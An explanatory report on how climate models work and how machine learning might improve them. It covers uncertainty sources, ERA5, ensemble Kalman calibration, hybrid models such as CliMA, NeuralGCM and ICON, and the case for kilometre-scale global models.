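# Machine learning for climate modelling and prediction: the case, the evidence and the governance questions

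## How climate models work and why their predictions are uncertain

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice to estimate how the climate will change as greenhouse gases build up. Governments use the results when they set emissions targets, and engineers and insurers use them to judge future floods, heatwaves and storms. Most climate models are based on known physics. In recent years researchers have also used machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from examples, to replace parts of a climate model or the whole model. Machine learning has already changed weather forecasting. How much it can help climate modelling depends on what limits the existing models. Some limits come from computing power or from poorly understood processes such as clouds, while others would remain even in a perfect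 model.

### Grid cells and parameterisations

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a three-dimensional grid. Each cell holds one value for each quantity in the model, such as temperature, humidity or wind. From the present values the program calculates how fast each one is changing, using equations for the motion of fluids and the flow of energy and water. It applies that change over a short time step, then repeats the calculation from the new state. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the procedure as

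∂φ/∂t = F(φ, t)

where φ stands for all the values in all the cells and F for the rules that give their rates of change. With half-hour steps, a simulated century takes about 1.75 million repetitions. An outside influence on the climate, which climate scientists call a forcing, enters through F. More carbon dioxide, for example, changes how the air absorbs and emits infrared radiation, and so changes the heating rate in each cell.

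The cells in a standard climate model are about 100 km wide, according to *Harnessing AI and computing to advance climate modelling and prediction* (Schneider, Behera and colleagues, 2023). The equations on the grid cannot represent anything smaller than a cell, and many important processes are smaller. Low-lying clouds, which have a large effect on the planet's energy balance, depend on air motions 1 to 10 m across. Turbulence continues down to about a millimetre, and cloud droplets and ice crystals form at scales of micrometres and less. A finer grid would capture more of these processes, but not all of them. Schneider and colleagues calculate that an atmosphere model with 1 km cells and 200 levels would have about 10¹¹ points, still too few by a factor of 10¹⁷ to capture all the turbulence in the air. Halving the width of the cells also increases the computation eightfold, because it quadruples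 their number and requires time steps half as long.

Modellers therefore represent small processes with parameterisations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of everything inside a cell from the cell's average values. For example, a cell 100 km wide may contain both clear sky and thick cloud, but the model has only one humidity value for it at each level. A parameterisation converts that average into a cloudy fraction, which the model uses to calculate how much sunlight reaches the ground. These formulas contain numbers that theory does not fix, such as one for how readily droplets merge into rain. Modellers adjust these numbers until the output resembles observations, a step called calibration.

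Small errors in these formulas grow into large ones. If a formula makes low clouds too thin, too much sunlight heats the surface across whole ocean basins, and the rain falls in the wrong places. Schneider and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the disagreement between models about greenhouse warming to how the models represent cloud droplets and ice crystals.

### Weather forecasts and climate predictions

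A weather forecast starts from the measured present state and predicts a particular future one, such as rain over Hamburg on Thursday afternoon. A climate prediction gives statistics under changed conditions, such as the number of days above 35 °C in a typical summer of the 2050s if carbon dioxide keeps rising. Small errors in the measured starting state grow quickly, and after about two weeks that state no longer helps predict the weather on a given day. The statistics can remain predictable for much longer because they depend on slowly changing conditions, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air.

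A model can forecast next week's weather well and still project the climate badly. Forecasting centres restart their models every day from fresh observations. As Schneider and colleagues explain, each restart pulls the simulated temperatures back toward the real ones and so hides faults in the model's energy balance. A climate model runs for decades without that correction, so the effects of those faults accumulate. Climate modellers also have much less feedback to learn from. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, but the signal of climate change emerges slowly from the noise of ordinary weather, and modellers must wait until 2070 to check a projection for that year.

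Forecasts can still help climate modellers test fast processes, though they reveal little about slow ones, such as the ocean's uptake of heat. Beucler and colleagues describe how the developers of CliMA, a hybrid model (a physics-based model with some components learned from data), used it to make forecasts of up to about 40 days. These runs exposed errors caused by how the model set up sea ice and represented gravity waves, which are ripples in the air that carry momentum upward. The gravity-wave errors appeared within a week.

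### Common experiments: CMIP and AMIP

The World Climate Research Programme has run the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) since the 1990s to compare climate models. CMIP sets the same experiments for every modelling group and makes the output public in a standard format. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) note in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* that the results have been central to every report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Most published work still uses the sixth phase, CMIP6. CMIP announced in June 2026 that its archive was ready to publish data from the seventh phase, CMIP7 (CMIP, 2026).

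*Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) lists the runs that every participating model must complete. These include a control run under pre-industrial conditions, a run in which carbon dioxide quadruples instantly, a run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and a simulation of the period since 1850. Further experiments simulate future climate under emissions scenarios.

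One required run, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) experiment, simulates only the atmosphere and land. Modellers prescribe the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, for 1979 to 2014 in the CMIP6 version. This takes less computation than simulating the ocean too, and it prevents errors in a simulated ocean from affecting the test of the atmosphere model. But the test is lenient because the input includes the observed warming of the sea surface, so a model can reproduce much of the recorded warming of the air without correctly representing how strongly carbon dioxide heats the ocean. AIMIP, a recent shared experiment for AI models of the atmosphere, uses the same design.

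### Where the uncertainty comes from

CMIP projections disagree, and Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, separate the reasons into three:

- *Internal variability* is fluctuation that the climate produces by itself, such as El Niño. Two runs of one model with the same emissions, begun from almost identical states, will have their hot years and wet decades at different times.
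- *Model uncertainty* comes from the choices that each group makes when it builds and calibrates its model.
- *Scenario uncertainty* comes from not knowing how much people will emit.

For a given place and time, Lehner and colleagues calculate the total variance as T = M + I + S, the sum of the model, internal and scenario variances. They measure I as the variance within an ensemble of 16 to 100 runs of a single model that differ only in their starting state. Averaging the runs cancels most of the chance fluctuation and leaves the forced response, which is the change caused by the forcing. M is the variance of the forced response across seven such models, and S is the variance across emissions scenarios. Simple addition is not strictly valid because the sources interact, but they report that a formula with interaction terms leads to similar conclusions.

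The relative contribution of each source of uncertainty changes with time. The following shares of total variance are for ten-year average temperature in the CMIP6 models, calculated at each location and then averaged over the globe. The share for internal variability is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Decade | Internal variability | Model uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
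| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

These shares depend on the set of models. In CMIP5, the previous generation, model uncertainty made up only 26% of the total at mid-century and scenario uncertainty 65%. CMIP6 models disagree more about the amount of warming, and their scenarios begin to diverge in 2014 rather than 2005.

The sources of uncertainty differ between rainfall and temperature, and between single places and the globe. For winter precipitation near Seattle, internal variability accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty even at the end of the century. Even a perfect model would not reduce that part. Deser, Lehner and colleagues, in *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*, call such limits irreducible, especially for regions and for single decades. A better model can still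 get the size of Seattle's fluctuations right, but current models disagree about the size of such fluctuations in some places. For summer rain in the Sahel in the first half of the century, internal variability contributes about 40% to 80% of the uncertainty, depending on the model used for the estimate.

The spread between models cannot reveal an error that they share. Dunne and colleagues give an example from the Pacific. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the east has cooled slightly, but the models on average show the opposite pattern. The observed trends lie at the edge of the CMIP6 range or outside it. Because ocean temperatures there affect clouds and weather around the world, the mismatch also casts doubt on regional projections far from the Pacific.

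### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists often summarise a model's response to greenhouse gases in one number, the equilibrium climate sensitivity. This is how much the global average temperature rises once carbon dioxide has doubled from its pre-industrial level and the climate has had time to settle. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2021 assessment (Allan, Arias and colleagues) gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C (a probability of at least 66%) and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C (at least 90%). These are still the IPCC's current figures, as it has not yet published its next assessment.

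The range is based on several lines of evidence, including past climates and observed warming, and it is narrower than the spread of the CMIP6 models. Those models also show more warming on average than the best estimate. Allan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback by which cloud changes amplify warming, which is about 20% larger in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. The IPCC could correct for this in global temperature by combining the model results with observations, but it found no comparably robust method for most other quantities.

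The range of future warming depends on both climate sensitivity and emissions. Under the IPCC's intermediate scenario, average warming in 2081–2100 is very likely to be 2.1 to 3.5 °C above the 1850–1900 level. The range is 1.0 to 1.8 °C under the very low scenario and 3.3 to 5.7 °C under the very high one. The new CMIP7 scenarios have a lower top end, but warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, a consortium of emissions modellers.

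### ERA5, the record that most AI models learn from

Weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites leave gaps, so there is no complete measured history of the atmosphere. A reanalysis fills the gaps with a physics-based model. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It reaches back to 1940 and gives the hourly state of the atmosphere on a 31 km grid with 137 levels.

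ERA5, described by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020) in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, processes observations in 12-hour windows. A short forecast from the previous window supplies a first guess, and the program calculates what each instrument would have measured if that guess were true. It then adjusts the state at the start of the window until the simulated measurements fit the real ones as closely as the estimated errors of both allow. The adjusted simulation becomes the record for those hours, and a forecast from it supplies the first guess for the next window. The system estimates uncertainty with a ten-member ensemble run at coarser resolution.

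ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) notes that most current AI weather models were trained on ERA5. Those models inherit its faults as well as its strengths. The Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* warns that changes in the observing system can create false trends, mainly in the upper stratosphere and above, and that ERA5's ensemble probably understates the uncertainty. Extremes in ERA5 can also be too weak. When windstorm Egon approached France in January 2017, instruments recorded a maximum gust of 40.6 m/s, but ERA5 gives 32.7 m/s. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that its successor, ERA6, gives 38.7 m/s on a 14 km grid. They expect to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027.

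### Machine learning in brief

A machine-learning model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters. Its developers give it training data, which for a weather model are pairs of atmospheric states a few hours apart. The model's task is to predict the later state from the earlier one. Beucler and colleagues write the usual form as

x̂(t+Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t−Δt), …)

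where x is the state of the atmosphere, x̂ the prediction, and f a neural network that supplies the change over the interval Δt. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a forecast of any length.

A loss function measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. A common loss is the average squared error, and the prediction that minimises it is the mean of all plausible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, that prediction is a half-strength storm in each. Models trained this way therefore tend to produce forecasts that are too smooth, with extremes that are too weak. Newer models avoid much of this smoothing by using losses that score a whole set of possible outcomes.

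Developers then check the model on a held-out test, which uses data kept out of the training. For a weather model this is usually a few recent years of ERA5. The test helps detect a model that has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out years come from nearly the same climate as the training years, so the test mostly measures interpolation, which is prediction within the range of conditions in the training data. A projection for a much warmer world is extrapolation. Checking it requires an out-of-distribution test, under conditions unlike any in the training data. Beucler and colleagues report signs of trouble already at the edge of the range, where AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes.

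The historical record is also limited for predicting climate because it contains only one course of events, in which greenhouse gases, aerosols and other forcings changed together. A network that learns from this record alone may attribute the effect of one forcing to another. This error would barely affect its forecasts of next week's weather, and would appear only in a scenario where the forcings no longer change together, such as one in which air pollution falls while carbon dioxide keeps rising.

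Researchers can add physics-based simulations of warmer climates to a network's training data and hold some back for testing. A good test score shows only that the network reproduces the physics-based model, which may itself be wrong about the Earth. Nobody can check physics-based models against a future climate either. Their advantage is that they rely on conservation of energy and the physics of radiation, which hold in any climate, although their calibrated cloud formulas may not.

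### What planners ask for

Engineers sizing a city's storm drains need to know how likely a given depth of rain is in that city in the 2050s. A global average is of little use to them. Schneider and colleagues describe a growing demand from planners, local officials and companies for local, probabilistic risk assessments. To meet it, researchers derive local detail from coarse model output, a step called downscaling, and feed the result into hazard models, some of which simulate floods metre by metre.

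Current climate models are a weak basis for estimating local risks such as flooding. A 100 km grid cell can cover a whole city along with the hills and coast around it, and downscaling cannot be relied on to correct a rain belt that the global model has misplaced. There are also too few runs to reliably estimate how often rare events occur. A flood with a 1% chance in any year will occur 0.3 times on average in a 30-year simulation. Fifty such runs will contain about 15 floods, enough to estimate the frequency to within roughly a quarter by simple counting, and a thousand would reduce the error to about 6%.

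Finer grids and larger ensembles compete for the same computing time. Halving the width of the grid cells takes as much computing as running the model eight times as often, and calibration also needs many runs. One way to divide the computing time, proposed by Schneider and colleagues in 2023, is to run large ensembles with cells of 10 to 50 km and use AI to fit the formulas for small-scale processes to data.

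## The case for AI with many simulations at moderate resolution

Schneider and colleagues made their 2023 proposal in response to one from other climate scientists for global models with 1 km cells, which only a few large centres could run. Schneider and colleagues agreed that such models can improve the simulation of storms and extreme rain, but argued that the same computing time would achieve more if modellers ran a coarser model about a thousand times and used AI to improve its formulas for clouds and other small processes.

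### Cost and the number of runs

If the number of vertical levels stays the same, the computation needed to simulate a year is proportional to 1/Δx³, where Δx is the cell width, so halving the width increases the computation eightfold.

| Cell width | Cost of one run (100 km run = 1) | Runs for the cost of one 1 km run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 km | 8 | 125,000 |
| 25 km | 64 | 15,625 |
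| 10 km | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 km | 1,000,000 | 1 |

One run at 1 km therefore takes as much computing as 1,000 runs of the same length at 10 km. Schneider and colleagues recommend cells of 10 to 50 km, and a run at 10 km takes 125 times as much computing as one at 50 km. A thousand runs at 10 km would take a million times as much as a single run at today's standard of 100 km, so a group without a very large computer would have to stay near 50 km.

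Modellers need the thousand runs to calibrate the formulas for small processes, measure how uncertain the calibrated values remain, and then produce projections that sample both this uncertainty and internal variability. In 2023 Schneider and colleagues expected ensembles of this size to remain infeasible at 1 km resolution for another decade. They are feasible with cells of 10 to 50 km, which are small enough to begin capturing tropical cyclones and the ocean eddies that affect how fast the sea takes up heat and carbon.

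A 1 km model needs calibration too, because it still cannot represent the air motions that control low clouds. In Caltech's *Artificial Intelligence is Key to Better Climate Models, Say Researchers*, Schneider estimates that simulating the low clouds over all the tropical oceans would require a computer about a hundred billion times faster than the fastest one available. Much of the case for moderate resolution depends on whether the largest errors in projections come from processes that both moderate-resolution and 1 km models miss. If they do, a 1 km model keeps those errors and takes too much computing power to calibrate. If the errors come mainly from storms that a 1 km model does capture, finer resolution is worth more than Schneider and colleagues allow, as advocates of kilometre-scale models maintain.

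### Why the models learn from climate statistics

Neural networks usually learn from inputs paired with correct outputs, but for many small processes nobody has those pairs. For example, satellites measure how much of the sky is cloudy, but not how fast each cloud mixes with the dry air around it, which the formula has to supply.

Schneider and colleagues propose two ways around this. One is to simulate a small patch of atmosphere on a grid fine enough to capture the clouds directly, and use the result as training data. Modellers can choose the patches that provide the most useful information, and can simulate warmer climates, for which no observations exist. The other is to run the global model with a trial formula, compare the resulting cloud cover with the satellite record, and adjust the formula.

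The comparison uses averages over months or years rather than the weather on particular days. After about two weeks, chaos makes even a perfectly calibrated model put storms in the wrong places, as Gjini, Morzfeld and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Ensemble Kalman Inversion Race*. Long averages barely depend on the starting state, so a mismatch in them suggests that the parameters are wrong. Climate projections also have to get these averages right. And because averages vary smoothly from place to place, modellers can compare a coarse model with much finer observations.

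Each comparison of averages requires a long run, and even long averages fluctuate by chance, so two runs with identical parameters give slightly different cloud cover. This noise creates false minima in the measure of error. When Gjini and colleagues tried a standard optimisation method that follows the slope of the error downhill, it became stuck on every test problem.

Averaging for longer does not always help. In *Parameter uncertainty quantification in an idealized GCM with a seasonal cycle* (2021), 90-day averages determined two parameters of a convection formula more accurately than 360-day averages. The annual average averages out the contrast between seasons, which contains information about how quickly convection responds.

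A model can also match an average for the wrong reasons, for instance by simulating too few clouds but making them too bright. Schneider and colleagues therefore want modellers to calibrate all the components together against many kinds of observation, so that errors are less likely to cancel unnoticed. This helps only where the errors affect the observations differently.

### How the ensemble Kalman method adjusts a parameter

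The method that Schneider and colleagues favour descends from work by the engineer Rudolf Kálmán in 1960. Weather forecasters use a version of it to correct the state of the atmosphere. For calibration, modellers use it to correct parameters. They run the model many times with different parameter values, see how the climate statistics vary with the parameters, and use that relationship to move every member of the ensemble towards the observations. Dunbar, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Convective Parameters in an Idealized GCM*, write the update as

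θₘ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = θₘ⁽ⁿ⁾ + C_θG (Γ + C_GG)⁻¹ (y − G(θₘ⁽ⁿ⁾))

where:

- θₘ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the set of parameter values in ensemble member m at round n;
- G(θ) is the set of climate statistics that the model produces with parameters θ;
- y is the same set of statistics from observations;
- Γ is the covariance of the noise, which combines measurement error with chance fluctuation in the averages;
- C_GG is the covariance of the simulated statistics across the ensemble;
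- C_θG is the covariance between the parameters and the simulated statistics.

An example with one parameter and invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose θ sets how fast clouds mix with dry air, so that a higher value gives less cloud. Three runs with θ = 1, 2 and 3 produce cloud cover of 70%, 60% and 50%, and the observed value is 55%. Across the three runs, C_θG is −10 and C_GG is 100. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, Γ is 25. The multiplier is then −10 / (25 + 100) = −0.08, and each run moves by −0.08 times its own mismatch:

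| Old θ | Simulated cover | Observed minus simulated | Change in θ | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | −15 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 60% | −5 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 50% | +5 | −0.4 | 2.6 |

Without noise, all three members would have reached the exact answer, 2.5, in one step. They stop short because part of the mismatch may be due to noise. The modellers then run the model again with the new values and repeat the calculation.

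The update needs only the output of complete runs, and a computing centre can do all the runs in a round at the same time. The update does not use the slope of the error, which would be hard to calculate for a climate model full of on-off switches, such as the one that starts convection. Gjini and colleagues compared several variants by counting how many runs each needed to reach a set accuracy. No variant was best in every test, but two performed well even when the starting guesses were poor. The tests used small systems of equations that imitate atmospheric chaos, some of them containing a neural network, rather than full climate models.

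### From one best value to a range of plausible ones

In the example, the gap between the highest and lowest θ shrank from 2 to 0.4 in one round. With further rounds, the ensemble converges on a single best fit, even if a range of values is compatible with the observations. The final spread therefore does not measure the uncertainty. A planner needs the range of compatible values to estimate the odds of a severe outcome.

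Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each parameter value in the light of the data:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × exp[−½ (y − G(θ))ᵀ Γ⁻¹ (y − G(θ))]

The first factor, p(θ), is how plausible the value seemed beforehand. The second shrinks as the mismatch with observations grows. The standard way to map this distribution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that accepts or rejects each step so that it visits values in proportion to their probability. Each step requires running the climate model to compute G(θ). Schneider and colleagues estimate the total at around a million runs.

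Cleary, Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrate, Emulate, Sample*, avoid most of these runs in three steps:

1. *Calibrate.* Apply an ensemble Kalman method and keep the parameters and resulting statistics from the runs.
2. *Emulate.* Fit a fast statistical function to these pairs, so that it predicts the climate statistics for parameter values that nobody has tried.
3. *Sample.* Carry out the random walk with this function in place of the climate model.

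The emulator in the second step predicts only how a set of statistics depends on the parameters. Unlike the emulators that some researchers propose as substitutes for climate models, it does not simulate weather or climate change. It can be accurate with few model runs because the calibration has already concentrated those runs around the best-fitting parameter values. It also smooths out the chance fluctuations that would otherwise trap the random walk.

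Schneider and colleagues estimate that this reduces a million runs to about a thousand. Dunbar and colleagues estimate a reduction from more than 100,000 runs to a few hundred. They tested the method on a simplified atmosphere above a uniform, shallow ocean. They chose the values of two convection parameters, generated artificial observations from the model, and then tried to recover the values. They used an ensemble of 100 members and did six sets of 100 runs, each run lasting 30 days, for a total of only about 49 simulated years. The ensemble settled within 10% of the true humidity parameter and within 30 minutes of the true timescale of two hours. The random walk of 200,000 steps on the emulator then gave a good approximation of the full probability distribution.

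This test was easy in one important respect: the artificial observations came from the same model, so the convection formula was certain to have the right form. A formula for real clouds may have the wrong form, and the method would then give a confident range of values for a faulty formula. Another difficulty is the number of parameters, which Gjini and colleagues note can reach hundreds, thousands or many more for a neural network inside a climate model. The Gaussian processes that Dunbar and colleagues used as their emulator generally don't work well with so many inputs. Cleary and colleagues suggest using neural networks as the emulator instead.

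### What the Climate Modeling Alliance has built

The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA) is the main attempt to carry out this plan. Founded in 2018, it brings together researchers from Caltech, MIT and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Its new model covers the atmosphere, ocean and land. Beucler and colleagues, some of whom work on the model, describe how it divides its calculations between physics and machine learning.

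Physical equations still calculate the large-scale motion of the air and the transfer of radiation. The solver for the air's motion conserves air mass, water and energy, even while the learned components are active, so a learned cloud formula can put moisture in the wrong place but cannot create water. In an editors' highlight for Eos in March 2026, Peter Lauritzen called this solver a benchmark in atmospheric modelling, partly for its energy conservation.

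CliMA's developers use machine learning where theory is weak and data are plentiful. One example is the turbulent exchange of air between clouds and their surroundings, which strongly affects how clouds respond to warming. They often train the model components for such processes first on fine-scale simulations of small areas. They then refine these components inside the global model, using ensemble Kalman methods and satellite measurements of properties such as cloud cover and liquid water in clouds.

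The argument for learning is different for snow. The physics of snow depth and reflectivity is complicated, but there are many measurements from cold and mild places, mountains and lowlands. Beucler and colleagues consider it plausible that these measurements already cover the conditions of a warmer world. If so, a learned snow formula would mostly interpolate. The surrounding model still enforces conservation of water and energy.

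For the same reason, CliMA calculates radiation with physical equations instead of a neural network. Carbon dioxide affects clouds both by warming the climate and by directly changing how clouds gain and lose infrared heat. These effects have grown together in the historical record, so a network could confuse them, just as it could confuse two forcings. Calculating radiation explicitly keeps them separate, even in a scenario where reflecting sunlight cools the planet while carbon dioxide stays high.

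Schneider hopes that calibration of this kind will also narrow the range of climate projections. Climate scientists have often tried to do this by finding a present-day quantity that correlates with future warming across many existing models, then giving less weight to models that get it wrong. That approach has had limited success, according to Schneider (2026), in *Hybrid Physics/AI Model of Turbulence, Convection, & Cloud Feedback in CliMA Model*. He proposes instead to calibrate one model directly with observations and let the remaining uncertainty in its parameters determine the range.

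There is still little evidence that CliMA works as a whole. Beucler and colleagues illustrate the model with a forecast for the third week after 9 July 1997, which captured the broad pattern of temperature and pressure and was more accurate than the long-term average. But this was one forecast, and the developers corrected it statistically afterwards. Any short forecast is also weak evidence of how the model's clouds would respond to decades of rising carbon dioxide.

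### Two other hybrid designs: NeuralGCM and ICON

NeuralGCM, a model from Google, is also a hybrid, but its developers chose nearly the opposite training method. Physical equations calculate the large-scale movement of air, and a neural network estimates the effects of everything else in each column of the atmosphere, including clouds and radiation. The developers wrote the physical part so that a computer can calculate how a small change in any of the network's parameters would alter the forecast. They could therefore run short forecasts, compare them with the recorded weather, and adjust the network and its interaction with the physics together.

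This gives NeuralGCM far more training examples, since every few hours of recorded weather provide a new one, while CliMA has to simulate a month or more to get one set of averages. It also suits large networks, because one calculation gives the adjustment for every parameter. Beucler and colleagues add that the design allows direct training on satellite measurements of rainfall, which has a daily cycle that conventional models reproduce poorly.

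The disadvantage is that NeuralGCM is trained for accuracy over a few days, which does not guarantee a realistic climate. Its network also learns radiation from the historical record along with everything else, whereas CliMA's developers consider it essential to keep radiation separate from the learned components. NeuralGCM's results in warmer climates test how much this matters.

A more cautious approach is to change one formula at a time in an established model. Developers of ICON, an atmosphere model from Germany, have done this in a version called ICON-A-MLe. They used machine learning to find an equation for cloud cover instead of inserting a neural network. Beucler and colleagues report that the new equation improved agreement with observations, provided the developers also recalibrated the remaining older formulas. Those formulas had probably been compensating for errors in the one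 it replaced.

For convection, ICON's developers combined a learned formula with the conventional one and gave the learned formula more weight where it was more confident. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) compares this mixture with the learned formula alone. In its examples, the learned formula alone violated the energy balance of an air column by up to 50 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide changes the planet's energy balance by only about 4 watts per square metre on average. The mixture nearly conserved energy, with an error more than 25 times smaller, although the learned formula still had about two thirds of the weight. Some of the improvement came from the training, which penalised physical inconsistencies.

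### Instability, old code and slow progress

Hybrid models have many critics, including some who want the approach to succeed. In *AI and climate modeling update* (2026), climate scientist Gavin Schmidt describes working hybrids as "a little thin on the ground". Learned components become unstable or produce nonsense more often than standard formulas do, he writes, and they are usually written in Python, which is harder than it sounds to connect to climate models written in the much older language Fortran. He concludes that hybrids are still mostly experimental and have advanced more slowly than expected.

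The instability arises because networks are trained without feedback from their own mistakes. According to *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019), researchers typically trained a network on stored output from a detailed simulation and checked it on more stored output before putting it into a climate model. The network's mistakes don't affect the stored data, but in a running model each mistake changes the next input, which may soon be unlike anything in the training data. The errors can then grow until the simulation fails.

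Developers have responded by training learned components on the effects they produce over time. *NORi* (2025) presents a formula for mixing in the upper ocean, in which a physical equation represents most of the mixing and small neural networks account for the water that turbulence draws up from below. Its developers trained it on how temperature and salinity evolved over two days, rather than on the mixing at each instant. It then ran stably for at least 100 simulated years in an idealised ocean basin, and its design conserves heat and salt. This shows that learned components are not inherently unstable, but a full climate model has many more ways to amplify an error.

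The difficulty of combining machine learning with old code is a weaker objection than it was. Ensemble Kalman methods treat the model as a black box, so modellers can use them to calibrate Fortran programs without rewriting them. This solves the training problem, but machine-learning components written in another language must still be connected to the Fortran code. CliMA's developers avoided that step by writing a new model for graphics processors, which took years. Equations like the one in ICON are an easier solution, since a programmer can type them into the existing code. Most recently, AI agents have begun to translate existing models. Gavin Schmidt points to work by Koldunov and colleagues from August 2026, in which agents quickly converted a full ocean model to JAX, a programming framework that runs on graphics processors and computes the gradients needed for training like NeuralGCM's.

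The complaint about slow progress is harder to answer. Researchers first ran a learned formula inside an atmosphere model in 2000, to speed up ECMWF's radiation calculation. The first three studies to do the same for moist convection came out in 2018, and all used a simulated planet covered entirely by water. Developers now have results from realistic models. Schmidt Sciences' *Five-Year Climate Research Effort Reshapes Climate Modeling, Expands Information Access* (2026) reports that learned ocean components reduced errors in North Atlantic surface temperature by 30 to 50% in existing models. That would be a large improvement, but the figure comes from the project's funder and concerns one region. Beucler and colleagues argue that hybrids have a shorter path into CMIP7 than full emulators do, because developers can replace single components of a mature model and keep the rest, including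 its carbon cycle.

In 2023, Schneider and colleagues called for an ensemble of a thousand runs of a calibrated model at a resolution of 10 to 50 km, which none of these results yet provides. The calibration method has worked in a simplified atmosphere, and learned components have worked in several models, but the proposal depends on both working together at full scale.

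## The case for global models at kilometre scale

In *The scientific challenge of understanding and estimating climate change*, Palmer and Stevens (2019) accept that existing models get the broad pattern of global warming right, but argue that they are too inaccurate to predict local changes in climate. Schneider and colleagues would use AI to improve the formula for storms, whereas Palmer and Stevens would remove that formula and calculate storms from the equations of motion, on a global grid with cells about 1 km wide.

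### Errors larger than the predicted change

Palmer and Stevens took three leading CMIP5 models and mapped, for June to August, each model's error in 1986–2005 and the change it predicted by 2081–2100 under high emissions. Over wide regions, the temperature error was at least as large as the predicted change. Rainfall errors were even larger relative to the predicted change, exceeding it by a factor of more than 20 in some places. The models' values for the planet's average surface temperature also differ by two to three times the warming observed so far. Graphs of global warming usually don't show these differences because they plot each model's departure from its own average.

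Palmer and Stevens argue that subtracting a model's error works for systems that respond in proportion to a disturbance, and that the climate often does not. A model that is always 2 °C too warm in Spain may still predict the right change there. But if the monsoon in a model never reaches a region that it reaches in reality, subtracting the error will not show how the rain there would change. Palmer and Stevens also doubt that modellers can remove such errors gradually, because six generations of models over about 30 years have not done so.

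They put much of the blame on the formulas that represent deep convection, the rising air that builds thunderstorms and carries heat and moisture to the upper atmosphere. A conventional formula uses only the averages of one grid column at a time, so a simulated storm cannot easily drift into the next cell or join others in a long-lived line, as real storms do. Tropical rain releases heat that drives winds across the globe, so errors in the formula also affect distant regions.

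A model with 1 km cells can directly simulate large storms, swirling ocean currents (eddies), and the winds around mountains and coasts. It still needs formulas for low clouds and for the droplets and ice in clouds. Palmer and Stevens propose adding random variation to these formulas so that the simulations reflect how uncertain the formulas are. They also see a role for learning from data where physics cannot settle the answer, so their disagreement with Schneider and colleagues is mainly about priorities.

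The best precedent for kilometre-scale global models is weather forecasting, where finer grids improved forecasts so much that nobody would return to the resolution of the 1980s to save computing time. Climate modellers cannot check their improvements as quickly, and Palmer and Stevens concede that no theory predicts how much a 1 km grid would improve regional projections.

### The proposal for shared international centres

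Few countries could pay for such models alone. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A CERN for Climate Change*, Palmer suggested in 2019 that an international initiative might need around $100 million a year, which he called modest compared with particle colliders and space telescopes. Julia Slingo and colleagues argued for a similar partnership in 2022 in *Ambitious partnership needed for reliable climate prediction*.

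Bauer, Stevens and Hazeleger (2021), in *A digital twin of Earth for the green transition*, added the idea of a digital twin, a simulation that observations continually correct and that users can steer. A water manager, for example, could use it to calculate what a new reservoir would do in a drier climate. Their method for combining the model with observations comes from weather forecasting. They argued that grants to separate laboratories could not produce such a system, because the models, software and computers have to be developed together.

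*Earth Virtualization Engines (EVE)* (Stevens, Adami and colleagues, 2024) proposes the largest version of the plan: three to five international centres, each with about €300 million a year and about 50 MW of electrical power. The total would be €0.9 to 1.5 billion a year, split about equally between staff, running costs and hardware. Each centre would produce small ensembles at kilometre scale alongside larger ones on coarser grids, and would train local experts to use them. The paper presents the centres as an addition to existing climate modelling, which would still be needed for longer timescales. In 2024 the plan consisted of separate demonstration projects, with no treaty or common budget.

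### What the models had achieved by 2026

The European Union launched its own programme, Destination Earth, in 2022. Its climate twin uses three global models, ICON, IFS-NEMO and IFS-FESOM, on the supercomputers LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum5 in Spain. *The Destination Earth digital twin for climate change adaptation* (Doblas-Reyes, Kontkanen and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of run: a 30-year control with conditions fixed at 1990 levels, a simulation of 1990–2014, and a projection for 2015–2040 under one fairly high emissions scenario. The projections have cells of about 5 km. A 20-year run at that resolution takes ICON about 0.6 million graphics-processor hours, so the programme can run only a small ensemble in each production cycle.

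In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran ICON on a grid with 1.25 km cells, using a version of the model that includes vegetation, ocean biology and the carbon cycle. The run used 20,480 chips of the German supercomputer JUPITER, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. SCREAM, an American model of the atmosphere and land, had earlier run faster on a coarser grid.

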